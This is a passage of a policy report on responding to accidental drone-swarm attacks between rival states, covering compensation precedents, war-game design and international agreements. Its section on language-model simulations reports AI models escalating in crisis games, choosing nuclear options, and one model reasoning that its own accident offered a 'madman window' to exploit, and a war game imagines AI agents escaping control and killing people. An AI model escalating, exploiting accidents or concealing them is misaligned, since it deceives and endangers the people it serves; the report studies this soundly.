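The frigate fires at any drone that approaches, but the captain does not fire on A's control ship unless that ship attacks or there is no other way to stop another wave. B demands an explanation. A replies that it has lost control of nine drones and recalled the others, and B's radar shows the recalled drones leaving. Within an hour A grounds every drone that runs the same software, and B withdraws its own swarms from the strait.

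B's analysts may still be working out whether the attack was an accident. But the attack is over, A has grounded the drones, and striking back would protect nobody, so B can wait whether or not it believes A.

The joint investigation could be modeled on the one into the attack on the American frigate Stark. On May 17, 1987, an Iraqi jet hit the ship with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. Iraq said it was an accident, and the United States accepted this. The Pentagon published an account of their joint inquiry 17 days after the attack. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Claims Stark Violated War Zone, Pentagon Says* (1987) reports that the two sides still disagreed about where the ship had been, and that the American team had not interviewed the pilot. The two countries still agreed on secret procedures to prevent another such attack. But both regarded Iran as an opponent, so they had more reason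 to cooperate than A and B would have.

The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq to Pay $27.1 Million to 37 Stark Victims’ Kin* reports that Iraq agreed in 1989 to pay the families $27.3 million, or about $738,000 for each sailor. A would owe the families of the 12 sailors $8.9 million at that rate, or $3 million at the Iran Air rate. Neither figure adjusts for inflation or covers the wounded or the ship. The Christian Science Monitor's *Iraq Agrees to Pay US Families for USS Stark Casualties* reports that the United States claimed $82.9 million for repairing the Stark, a claim Iraq had not discussed when it agreed to pay the families. A and B should therefore set the payment per death in advance and deal with the ship separately. A could then pay the families within 30 days, while engineers were still estimating the cost of repairs.

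Now suppose the experts discover on day 12 that someone loaded a picture of the frigate into the nine drones on the morning of the attack. This makes it less likely that the attack was an accident, but it doesn't show who gave the order. If it was a rogue officer, A still owes full compensation, because a state answers for its armed forces even when they exceed their orders. B would not need to strike if A had arrested the officer and the swarm was still grounded.

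The case for force would be much stronger if B obtained an order from A's naval headquarters and saw a second swarm preparing to launch. B could then destroy that swarm and the ship carrying it, and would have to report the strike to the Security Council immediately. Sinking an unrelated frigate to avenge the 12 sailors would go beyond self-defense.

### Attacks disguised as accidents

The most serious objection is that a lenient response invites deliberate attacks. If A can destroy a radar and avoid retaliation by apologizing, it may decide that destroying the radar is worth having to apologize. Strict compensation reduces this temptation because A pays the full cost whether or not B can prove the attack was deliberate.

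Using hypothetical figures, suppose destroying the radar is worth $500 million to A. Compensation for the radar and the casualties would cost A $200 million, and grounding its swarms for three months would cost another $150 million. A 20 percent chance of exposure, which would cost A $1 billion in retaliation and lost trade, would add an expected $200 million. The total of $550 million would exceed the value of destroying the radar. Without compensation and grounding, the expected cost would be only $200 million, and A could expect to gain $300 million from the attack.

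An honest government would also lose $350 million in an accident, so it has a strong reason to test its swarms. But if A were planning an invasion, destroying the radar might be worth billions to it, and no realistic payment would deter the attack. B would then have to rely on spare radars and good defenses.

A limit on repeated accidents would prevent A from repeatedly excusing attacks as accidents. If A's swarms cause one serious accident every 20 years on average, the chance of two or more in a given year is about 1 in 830, assuming the accidents are independent. Two in a year would therefore suggest either deceit or an unrepaired fault in every drone. Grounding the drones would address both, so B need not know which it is. The agreement could double the compensation for a second accident within a year and keep the swarms grounded until outside experts approved the repair. After a third,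 it could ban A from flying armed swarms near B for five years.

Buchan's test supports such a rule, because A can foresee a failure that has happened before. But the ICJ's ruling on the oil platforms suggests that a series of small incidents doesn't automatically add up to an armed attack. Exceeding the limit should therefore lead to heavier payments and longer groundings, not an automatic right to bomb A.

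B could also abuse the limit by jamming A's drones to cause "accidents" and get the drones grounded. The agreement should exclude any accident that B caused, and both sides would need to record radio and satellite signals near the border to settle disputes over who was responsible.

### Thresholds and pressure at home

If B announces that it will retaliate after 20 deaths, A may think it can safely kill 19 people. The rivals could avoid this by publishing the six steps without a casualty figure and tying each step to whether A stops the attack, grounds its drones and cooperates. Complete secrecy would also be dangerous, because A might cross a line it didn't know about. B should therefore tell A plainly which actions would prevent retaliation, but keep private how much force it would use and when.

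Public anger is harder to plan for. A week after the Vincennes shot down the airliner, 61 percent of Americans in a poll opposed compensation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan OKs Payments to Iran Jet Victims' Kin* (1988). Senator John McCain wanted to withhold the money until Iran arranged the release of nine American hostages in Lebanon. Reagan made the offer anyway. In the case of the Chinese embassy, the $28 million had to go through Congress. Legislatures could reduce such delays by approving a compensation fund before any accident and barring anyone from tying the payments to other disputes.

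B's leaders would face the opposite pressure, to punish A. An agreement already in force would let them point to steps A had to take at once, such as grounding its swarms and compensating the families of the dead. Both governments could also promise to publish each other's apologies within 24 hours, so that B's public would not spend days hearing only about the attack, as China's did in 1999. The promise would be easy to break, and a leader who wanted a war could still use the deaths to start one.

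## Testing the response plan in war games

A response plan that looks complete can still fail because nobody can find the translator or because two of its steps contradict each other. In a war game, people play the decision-makers in an invented crisis, so governments can discover such faults before a real accident. Published games and computer simulations also offer some evidence about how leaders might respond to a stray swarm.

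### Setting up the game

Designers should start with a more specific question than "Does the plan work?", and the game's results should be able to show that the answer is no. For example, they could ask whether letting B's duty officer send an alert before finishing internal checks gets A's drones recalled before they reach the radar station.

The game needs a team for each country, in separate rooms. Each team should have a duty officer, a military commander and a head of government, and Country A's team also needs someone to operate the swarm. Umpires control the sensors, the weapons and the rest of the world. Ideally, officials from each country play their own side, because a team of Americans playing China would mainly show what Americans expect China to do. If the governments refuse, retired officers from both countries could take the officials' place.

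B's players must not know whether the attack was an accident. Before each run, the umpires could draw one of five cards: a malfunction, a takeover by an outsider, an unauthorized launch, an exercise that B misreads, or an attack that A's government ordered. They would show each team only what it would see in that case. After a takeover, for example, A's screens would look normal. If the card is a deliberate attack, the umpires would secretly tell A's leaders that they ordered it and must pass it off as an accident. Without runs in which the attack is deliberate, B's players would soon learn that every strike is a mistake, and a plan that requires B to be patient would always look wise.

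The game should run in real time for at least the first hour. If the drones are 20 minutes away, the players get 20 minutes, and in that time they have to use the incident channel, wait for an answer and find a minister in another building. Umpires can't play automated defenses by hand at that speed, so each team should write its standing orders before the game, and software should carry them out every 30 seconds, as in the simple model of escalation. Otherwise the game would leave out the exchange of fire that makes a flash war fast.

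To measure the effect of a rule, designers can randomly assign half the groups to play with it and half without it, and should keep everything else the same. If the groups with the rule also had a faster telephone line, nobody could tell whether the rule or the line had helped.

### How many games are enough

A single game is enough to show that the plan has a flaw, for example if B's missiles launch while the translator is still working on A's explanation. A game that ends well is much weaker evidence that the plan works. If B's players identify the cause correctly in ten runs out of ten, the true error rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. It would take 59 runs without an error to bring that limit below 5 percent.

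Comparing two versions of a plan takes even more runs than testing one. Suppose a new rule cuts wrong attributions from 40 percent of runs to 20 percent. Designers would need about 80 runs with the rule and 80 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement.

Heads of government don't have time for 160 games, but duty officers could rehearse the first call repeatedly, and ministers could join only the few games that need political decisions. RAND has shown how much researchers can do with busy people. A report in the *Infinite Potential* series (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus.

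### Losing a drone and losing people

The clearest evidence on how people respond to the loss of a drone comes from *Wargame of Drones* (2022), by MIT political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams. In the scenario, an invented country called Katunia had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory, and each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response. He told four teams that the aircraft was a Predator drone. He told the other three that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died.

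None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike, but all three teams in the crewed group did. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one drone team agreed. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If three of the seven teams had been inclined to strike regardless of what the United States had lost, random assignment would have put all three in the crewed group only one time in 35. But seven teams are too few to establish how large the effect is.

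Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who preferred milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived. Russia's responses to two Turkish shootdowns in 2015 fit this pattern. Russia publicly ignored the loss of a drone in October, but after Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria.

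The teams that lost a drone feared that doing nothing would invite more attacks, so they proposed sanctions, fighter escorts for later drones or a show of force. One team threatened to strike if Katunia attacked another drone. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if attacks on drones continue, especially for a country with few drones.

In RAND's 2020 war game, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also set their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve. This would be dangerous in a swarm crisis, because a commander who signals resolve by giving machines more freedom also makes them harder for people to stop. RAND adds that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. The study was exploratory, and it shows that speed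 can cause escalation but not how often it would.

Losing a drone seems to calm people, while machine speed seems to worsen a crisis. These results concern different stages of a crisis, so they conflict less than they seem to. Lin-Greenberg's players had half an hour to discuss a single shootdown that was already over, with no automated weapons firing back. RAND's result concerns what can happen when machines act before people have had that discussion. A swarm accident could begin with machines acting first, and people might have time to talk only after several exchanges of fire.

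The two sides would also suffer different losses. A would lose machines when B shot them down, but B might lose people, like the 12 sailors in the earlier frigate example. If Lin-Greenberg's result holds for swarms, the calming effect would then apply mainly to A, the side that caused the accident. A's leaders would probably tolerate the loss of their drones, while B's leaders would want to strike back.

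Designers could test whether machine speed or deaths matter more to escalation by running four versions of the same game. The swarm would kill either 12 people or nobody, and B's defenses would either return fire automatically or wait for a person's order. If machine speed matters most, the versions with automatic fire should escalate even when nobody dies. If deaths matter most, the versions with deaths should escalate further, whether or not a person has to order the return fire.

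Calmer responses to each incident do not necessarily make war less likely. According to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, an account of a talk about Lin-Greenberg's book, drones also make leaders more willing to start confrontations, because no crew is in danger. If drones halved the chance that an incident would escalate but tripled the number of incidents, the total risk would rise by half. A game that starts with the shootdown can't measure whether drones make incidents more common, because its designers have already decided that the drone will be there.

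### When players do not know who attacked or how

RAND came closer to testing attribution in 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which groups of 11 to 14 people played the president's senior advisers. In the first turn, a cyberattack had turned vehicles, drones and robots against people and killed 26 in Los Angeles. The players didn't know who was responsible until the second turn, set a week later, when they learned that AI agents beyond anyone's control had done it.

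The players wanted very different responses depending on whom they suspected. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move forces to deter or preempt Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI agent had escaped control, they wanted to work with China quickly to stop it from spreading. They saw these responses as incompatible, so a wrong guess in the first hours could have made China an enemy when they needed its help.

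They also looked for steps that would be right whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised. The first two steps of the agreed response to a swarm accident, shooting down the attackers and demanding an explanation, would also be right whoever was responsible.

The players asked for a way to tell an accident from an attack, a response plan prepared in advance and a back channel to China. Their requests don't show whether these tools would have led to better decisions. Smith and colleagues say that future groups may have some of them, which would allow a comparison. They changed the scenario slightly between the four runs, so differences among the groups that have already played are hard to interpret.

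CSIS tested the related fear that a crisis becomes more dangerous when one side does not know how far its rival relies on AI. In early 2023 it randomly assigned 29 people, each with at least ten years of national security experience, to two groups. Both played Green State in a dispute with Purple State, another nuclear power. One group had an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, while the other learned only that these capabilities were unknown. Purple escalated in each of three rounds, following a script the players did not know about.

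In the first round, the players picked three responses from a menu of 24, and the groups' choices showed no statistically significant difference. More than 60 percent of players in each group combined different kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and military moves. The group without the estimate did reach out to Purple more. CSIS expects gaps in intelligence about a rival's algorithms to make escalation more likely once fighting has begun.

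CSIS is right that most earlier games illustrated the dangers of military AI without testing them, but its own test was small. If half of one group chose a particular response, about 93 percent of the other group would have had to choose it for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The players also had time to talk before choosing. The result is therefore weak evidence against RAND's finding that fast weapons can escalate a conflict before people have talked.

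The game with the most experts involved an accident with an AI weapon. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) began with 107 experts and later grew to 214 in 48 teams. Players advised the American president while small Chinese militia vessels surrounded a carrier group near Taiwan. They first set the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. By the second move, the president had used the weapon regardless of their advice, and a misfire had killed members of the Chinese militia.

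The designers varied the weapon's stated accuracy and its crew's level of training, but neither had a statistically significant effect on the experts' choices. Whether China then sought to escalate did have a significant effect. This suggests that the owner of a swarm will pay more attention to what its rival does after an accident than to the weapon's technical details. However, the players knew that the weapon had misfired, so the game did not test whether the victim would have believed it was an accident.

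In the games by Lin-Greenberg, CSIS, Lamparth's team and Smith's team, people played only one of the governments, and the rival was scripted. These games therefore could not reveal the failures that planners most need to find, such as a rival ignoring a telephone call because its leaders are still arguing, or refusing an apology that it was expected to accept.

### Simulations with language models

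Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can play every side of a crisis, so war games can be run far more often than if ministers had to be assembled for each one. The best-known early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), is now mainly of historical interest. In each run, copies of one model controlled eight invented nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, running each one ten times in each of three scenarios.

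All five models escalated at first, even in a scenario that began without a conflict, and none significantly de-escalated later. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, which had no safety training, chose nuclear actions about 7 percent of the time. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) summarize a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, which found that 12 later models posed similar dangers and that stronger reasoning did not remove them.

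Such results are hard to interpret without knowing what people would have done, so Lamparth and colleagues had three models play the same Taiwan game as their human experts. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models resembled the experts less. The models also could not convincingly imitate a team. Their simulated discussions contained little disagreement, and they chose much the same actions whether the researchers described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths.

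Small changes to a war game's set-up can greatly affect how much a language model escalates. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the conflict-free scenario from Rivera's study with a small model, Mistral-7B. Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, from 1.0 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48 percent. A short instruction to think about de-escalation cut the score by 57 percent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. But they did not measure whether the simulated nations achieved their goals, and a nation that gave in to every demand would also have received a low escalation score.

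Two 2026 studies used much newer models. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* and collected about 380,000 answers. They asked every question five times, and in the crisis scenarios a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 percent of the questions. An official who asks a model what to do about a stray swarm could therefore get quite different advice by asking again. ERNIE chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 percent of its answers, the lowest share, and GLM did so in 23 percent, the highest. Seven of the eight models chose these options most often when advising North Korea.

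*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) comes closest to testing a hidden accident. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 matches. Each turn, both sides announced an intended action and secretly chose their actual one. Occasionally the simulation replaced the chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action had been changed knew it was an accident. This happened at least once in 86 percent of the matches.

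The models sometimes tried to profit from their own accidents. GPT-5.2 reasoned that one accident had opened a "'madman' window" because its opponent might now think it unpredictable. A human team playing A should also be free to exploit an accident instead of admitting it. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars launched by a model were accidents, in which GPT-5.2 chose extreme steps short of all-out war and the simulation raised them to the top of the scale.

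GPT-5.2 also escalated further in matches with a deadline. On a scale where 1,000 means all-out nuclear war, the median of its highest actions was 175 in matches without a deadline and 900 in matches with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference. Still, designers should check how people respond to the waiting period in the response plan. B's leaders might use the time to gather evidence, or they might come to see the end of the period as the moment to strike.

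No model in Payne's matches chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Real governments make concessions after accidents, as the United States did when it paid for the damage to the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. A simulation in which no side makes concessions would be a poor test of a plan that depends on apologies, groundings and compensation.

The table lists the models in each study.

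| Study | Models | Amount of play |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat | 10 runs per model and scenario |
| Lamparth and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o | 80 games per configuration |
| Elbaum and Panter | Mistral-7B | 10 runs per setting |
| Payne | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | 21 matches |
| Jensen and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3 | 5 answers per question |

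By December 2026, even the newest of these models were no longer the most capable available. The older results cannot show whether their successors are calmer or more aggressive. The results also depend on the instructions a model is given, since a few dozen words more than halved one model's escalation score.

The simulations are even weaker evidence about swarm software, which is not given a briefing about a rival's resolve and asked whether to threaten nuclear war. They are more relevant to AI systems that advise commanders or draft options for ministers. For testing a response plan, they are most useful as an easy way to look for surprising sequences of events, which designers can then test with human players.

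### Scoring the plan

Three measurements would cover most of what the plan is supposed to achieve.

Time to first contact runs from the moment B's radar detects the swarm until A's duty officer acknowledges the alert. If A notices the problem first, it runs from that moment until B acknowledges. Designers should report the slowest runs as well as the median, because the median could be four minutes even if one call in ten takes half an hour. They should also count the runs in which nobody answered. Otherwise, a line that often failed could appear fast.

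The umpires find the share of wrong attributions by asking B's leaders at fixed times how likely they think it is that A's government ordered the attack, then comparing the answers with the card. They must count both accidents mistaken for ordered attacks and ordered attacks mistaken for accidents, because a team that always assumed an accident would never start a war by mistake but would miss every real attack.

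The umpires can also score the leaders' confidence by squaring the difference between the stated probability of an accident and the truth, counted as 1 for an accident and 0 for an attack. A team that said 80 percent would score 0.04 if it was an accident and 0.64 if it was an attack. A team that always said 50 percent would score 0.25, so a team with useful evidence should average less than that.

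The last measurement is the highest level of force that either side reaches:

- Level 0: nobody fires.
- Level 1: B fires only at the drones.
- Level 2: either side attacks the launcher, ship or battery involved.
- Level 3: either side attacks other military targets.
- Level 4: either side attacks nuclear forces or their warning and command systems.
- Level 5: either side uses a nuclear weapon.

The highest level of escalation reached in a game is more informative than a total escalation score. In the scoring system that Rivera and colleagues used, an act of posturing counts 4 points and a nuclear attack 60, so fifteen acts of posturing score the same as one nuclear attack. Designers should also score accidental and deliberate attacks separately, because the side under attack may need more force to stop a deliberate one.

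The results below are invented. They cover 20 runs without the plan and 20 with it. In each set, the attack was an accident in 16 runs.

| Measurement | Without the plan | With the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to first contact | 13 minutes | 5 minutes |
| No contact within 20 minutes | 5 of 20 runs | 2 of 20 runs |
| B took an accident for an attack | 6 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| B took an attack for an accident | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
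| An accident went beyond level 1 | 7 of 16 | 3 of 16 |

The plan looks better on every line but one. Even if it had no effect on the use of force, chance would produce a gap at least as favorable as the one in the last line about one time in eight. The fourth line might mean that the plan makes B too trusting, but four attacks are too few to tell. The next games should include more deliberate attacks.

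Before the first game, both governments should agree on what counts as failure. For example, they could reject any version of the plan under which B strikes A's territory after A has recalled the drones. If they wait until they see the results, the officials who wrote the plan will be tempted to explain away bad results.

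## Bringing other states into the agreement

A plan that two rivals have tested leaves out most of the countries a stray swarm could reach. One night in November 2026, a single drone crossed Lithuania, Poland, Latvia and Estonia. Governments could widen the plan by starting with the two rivals, with a group of like-minded states, or with a forum open to all states. They have tried all three approaches for military AI, but the resulting texts mostly concern lawful use and human control, and contain little about accidents.

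### Starting with the two rivals

Two governments can usually agree faster than sixty, and an agreement between the United States and China would cover the swarms most likely to start a war between them. In a report for CNAS, Shugart adds that other states may follow once two powerful ones adopt a rule. This happened with the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement between Washington and Moscow. Britain signed its own version with the Soviet Union in 1986, and West Germany, France, Italy and Canada did the same by the end of the decade.

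Either rival can make an agreement fail by refusing to sign it or by ignoring it after signing. The United States and China have made agreements about military encounters at sea and in the air since 1998, but Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre note in a 2021 CNAS report that incidents continued.

A third country can also cause an agreement between two rivals to fail. If B promises to give A five minutes to recall its drones, but B's ally doesn't know about the promise, the ally's ships may fire on A's launch site before the five minutes are up.

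### Starting with like-minded states

A group of friendly governments can adopt a rule without risking an outsider's veto. Shugart argues that such groups create "islands" of agreement that can influence other states, and that whoever proposes a rule first gets to define the problem. But the rivals who most need the rule can ignore it.

The United States took this route with its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The nonbinding declaration says that military AI must comply with international law and that a responsible human chain of command must remain accountable for it. According to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), the declaration appeared in February 2023, and 32 states had endorsed it by that November. The number soon reached 53, but The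 Blaze, an American news outlet, reported that Brazil, China, India, Russia and Saudi Arabia had not endorsed it. Horowitz put the total at 60 in 2026.

Washington does not appear to have withdrawn its support for the declaration. It still prefers voluntary rules, such as those in the declaration, to binding ones. But there is little public sign that the Trump administration is recruiting more endorsers, and in February 2026 it declined to sign a similar text at a summit in Spain.

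That summit was the third in a series on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started.

| Summit | Text | Who endorsed it |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | A "call to action" | About 60 states, including the United States and China |
| Seoul, September 2024 | A "blueprint for action" | About 60 states, including the United States but not China |
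| A Coruña, February 2026 | A list of 20 principles | 35 of the 85 states present, without the United States or China |

Russia endorsed none of the three texts, and the series has lost the support of the two countries whose swarms matter most in the Pacific. Because all three texts were voluntary, the fall in support may have more to do with worsening relations among governments than with the wording.

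### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The main forum open to all states for discussing autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states. The United States, Russia and China all belong, as do many countries that a stray swarm could hit. But its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

States met in Geneva from November 16 to decide whether to start negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding text or were open to one, according to Jurist, a legal news service. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort to start negotiations and wanted to finish them within a year. A larger group led by Ireland had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous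 Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Guardian.

The United States argued for voluntary norms and largely wanted to leave controls to individual governments. Russia said existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. It also blocked the agenda on the first day, and its chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. China was willing to accept a new protocol, as were Iran, Ukraine and many European states, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). China's willingness is weak evidence of what it would sign, because agreeing carried little risk while Russia was certain to object.

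The positions of some American allies are also unclear. Bot Mutiny's first article lists France and Germany among 50 states that called in October for a strict negotiating mandate, while its second lists both among the countries that resisted a binding law in November. The two governments may have changed their minds, or may have wanted the negotiations to produce a voluntary text.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. On Friday afternoon the delegates were discussing a "framework protocol." During the night this became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements." At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the draft still told states to "negotiate" and mentioned prohibitions. By 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty,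 and blames both Russia and the United States. Diplomats quoted by The Guardian accused Russia of stalling in bad faith but said the Americans were looking for a compromise.

The final text gives a group of government experts until 2028 to draft an instrument, and members will decide later whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a significant step forward, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the United Nations secretary-general had wanted treaty negotiations to begin in 2026.

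States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as states did when they banned antipersonnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither ban. A treaty without them might still put pressure on them to limit autonomous weapons, but it would not oblige them to call a neighbor when a swarm went astray.

### What the texts say about accidents

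The American declaration includes safeguards against accidents but doesn't deal with notification. AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists lawful use, oversight, testing, safeguards and training as its main requirements. The safeguards include the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. A government could meet all of these requirements without telling anyone that it had lost control of forty drones.

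The summit texts are no more specific. The Seoul blueprint encourages confidence-building measures in general terms, and the A Coruña principles encourage states to share information about how they oversee military AI, but neither requires states to report an accident.

The experts in Geneva started from a draft that, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), contains what is needed to protect people in armed conflict and support compliance with humanitarian law. Those aims apply mainly once fighting has begun. When a swarm crosses a border in peacetime, the two governments are instead trying not to start a war.

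Older agreements are more useful models. Under the Vienna Document, a set of military confidence-building measures for Europe, a state whose forces are involved in a hazardous incident should quickly inform the other participants. An affected state may ask for an explanation and should get a prompt reply. The wording is broad enough to cover a stray swarm. However, China does not take part, and Russia has stopped sharing much of the information the document calls for.

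A universal duty to report accidents is also possible. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which the Soviet Union, the United States and China all joined. It requires a state to report a reactor accident that could spread radiation across borders, but leaves reports of accidents with nuclear weapons, the states' most sensitive weapons, voluntary. The precedent suggests that governments can agree quickly, although it took a disaster to persuade them.

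### The autonomous incidents agreement

Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in their 2021 report. It would set rules of behavior for autonomous craft, especially at sea and in the air. Governments would share information before sending them into disputed areas, and their armed forces would consult when questions arose, perhaps over a hotline during an incident. The agreement would not have to be legally binding, but Horowitz and Scharre think it should be in writing so that everyone knows what to expect.

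Besides the 1972 agreement, they draw on maritime prize law, which governed how warships and privateers treated other ships in wartime. Captains were out of contact with their governments for long periods, much as a swarm may be after its radio link fails. The rules specified which ships captains could attack, how to identify themselves and how to treat a captured crew.

Prize law also shows how such rules collapse. Submarines in the First World War could obey it only by surfacing, which exposed them to attack, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed. Horowitz and Scharre therefore want rules that states have their own interest in following. A duty to report lost drones might meet that standard in peacetime, because a government that warns its rival is less likely to have its own bases attacked in retaliation. During a war, the enemy would learn from such a warning which drones could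 not defend themselves.

One of their suggestions could still let an accident start a flash war. A state could announce that its autonomous craft will never shoot first but will fire back if attacked. If every state did this, they write, the result could be stable. But if one drone fired by mistake, the other side's machines would treat that as the first shot, and an automatic exchange could begin. States would need to pair the promise with a limit on automatic return fire.

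Horowitz returned to the idea in 2026, writing that the 1972 agreement had reduced the risk of accidental conflict only "mildly" and that a new one would work best in peacetime. Horowitz still sees value in a new agreement because it is hard to convince a rival that a software failure was an accident, and states that have agreed on the danger have more reason to notify each other. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, also cited the 1972 agreement as an example in February 2020, when he called for confidence-building measures with the United States that would cover military AI.

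The proposal does not specify who must be notified or what they must be told. A notification clause could require a state that loses control of an armed drone to warn every country the drone could still reach. For a drone with two hours of fuel and a speed of 150 kilometers an hour, that means every country within 300 kilometers. The clause should apply even before the state knows why it lost control, as the 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union does for unexplained nuclear incidents.

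A written rule would also help the victim afterward. Lawfare points out that lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of planned wrongdoing, and easier still without agreed rules to cite. Without a notification clause, a government that stayed silent for two days could say it had broken no promise.

### Which states to approach first

The three routes have different weaknesses, so governments do not have to finish one before starting another.

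| Route | Main advantage | Who can block it | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rivals | It binds the owners of the most dangerous swarms | Either rival | Long-standing agreements between Washington and Moscow, and a US-China channel that neither side has said is open |
| Like-minded states | It can start at once | No outsider, though rivals can ignore it | Sixty endorsers of the American declaration, without China or Russia |
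| Universal forum | It includes the rivals and the countries a swarm could hit | Any member, where consensus is the rule | Two more years of talks on autonomous weapons |

Like-minded states should probably be the first to commit to notification, because they can promise to warn everyone, including rivals that haven't signed. If Japan's navy lost control of a swarm, a call to Beijing would be useful whether or not China had made the same promise. The group could publish its message format and telephone contacts for other states to copy.

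The United States and China could then adopt the same format for their own channel. They should not wait for the larger group to settle every detail, because an agreement among friendly states does little to prevent escalation between these two countries, where the danger is greatest.

A good next step would be to take the agreement to a regional body that includes both rivals. In 2014 the Western Pacific Naval Symposium, to which the American and Chinese navies both belong, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. Shugart points out that the later US-China memorandum refers to this code. The two countries built on a text that a wider group had already accepted, so a bilateral agreement does not always have to come first.

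The Geneva talks should come last. Supporters could ask the experts to add a notification clause to the 2028 instrument, and even a voluntary clause would reach states that belong to no alliance. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) reports that the United Nations has also opened a new forum on military uses of AI, but governments could use it to start negotiations over. Horowitz and Scharre warn that this happened with cyber operations, where several competing sets of talks produced little.

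Using one format everywhere would limit that damage. If ten states each negotiated separately with the other nine, they would need 45 agreements, and sixty states would need 1,770.

### What allies and middle powers can do

An ally's radar can give the victim more time. In the earlier example, B first detected the drones at 20 kilometers and had eight minutes before they arrived. If a neighboring ally's radar picked them up at 80 kilometers and passed on the track at once, B would have 32 minutes. To reveal less about its radar, the ally could share only times, positions and headings instead of the raw data. Its recording would also help investigators because A could not dismiss it as B's fabrication, although A might distrust the ally almost as much as it distrusts B.

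Countries close to neither side are better placed to host an investigation. The international commission that examined Russia's 1904 attack on British fishing boats met in Paris and reported about four months after the attack. France was Russia's ally but had recently settled its own disputes with Britain, and admirals from five countries sat on the commission. A swarm investigation would have to work faster, so the host could keep a wreckage laboratory and a secure room for reading flight logs ready at all times.

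A middle power can also carry messages when the rivals are not speaking. Switzerland has represented American interests in Iran since 1980. After the United States killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in January 2020, the Swiss embassy in Tehran passed messages between the two governments within hours. A channel that takes hours would be too slow to recall a swarm 20 minutes from its target, but it could be fast enough to stop a reprisal the next morning.

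Alliances also have to decide who speaks for them when a swarm hits one of their members. NATO has 32 members, and its council decides by consensus. If A's drones destroyed a radar in Lithuania while Italian jets were on patrol there, A might receive conflicting messages from Vilnius, Rome, Washington and NATO headquarters within an hour.

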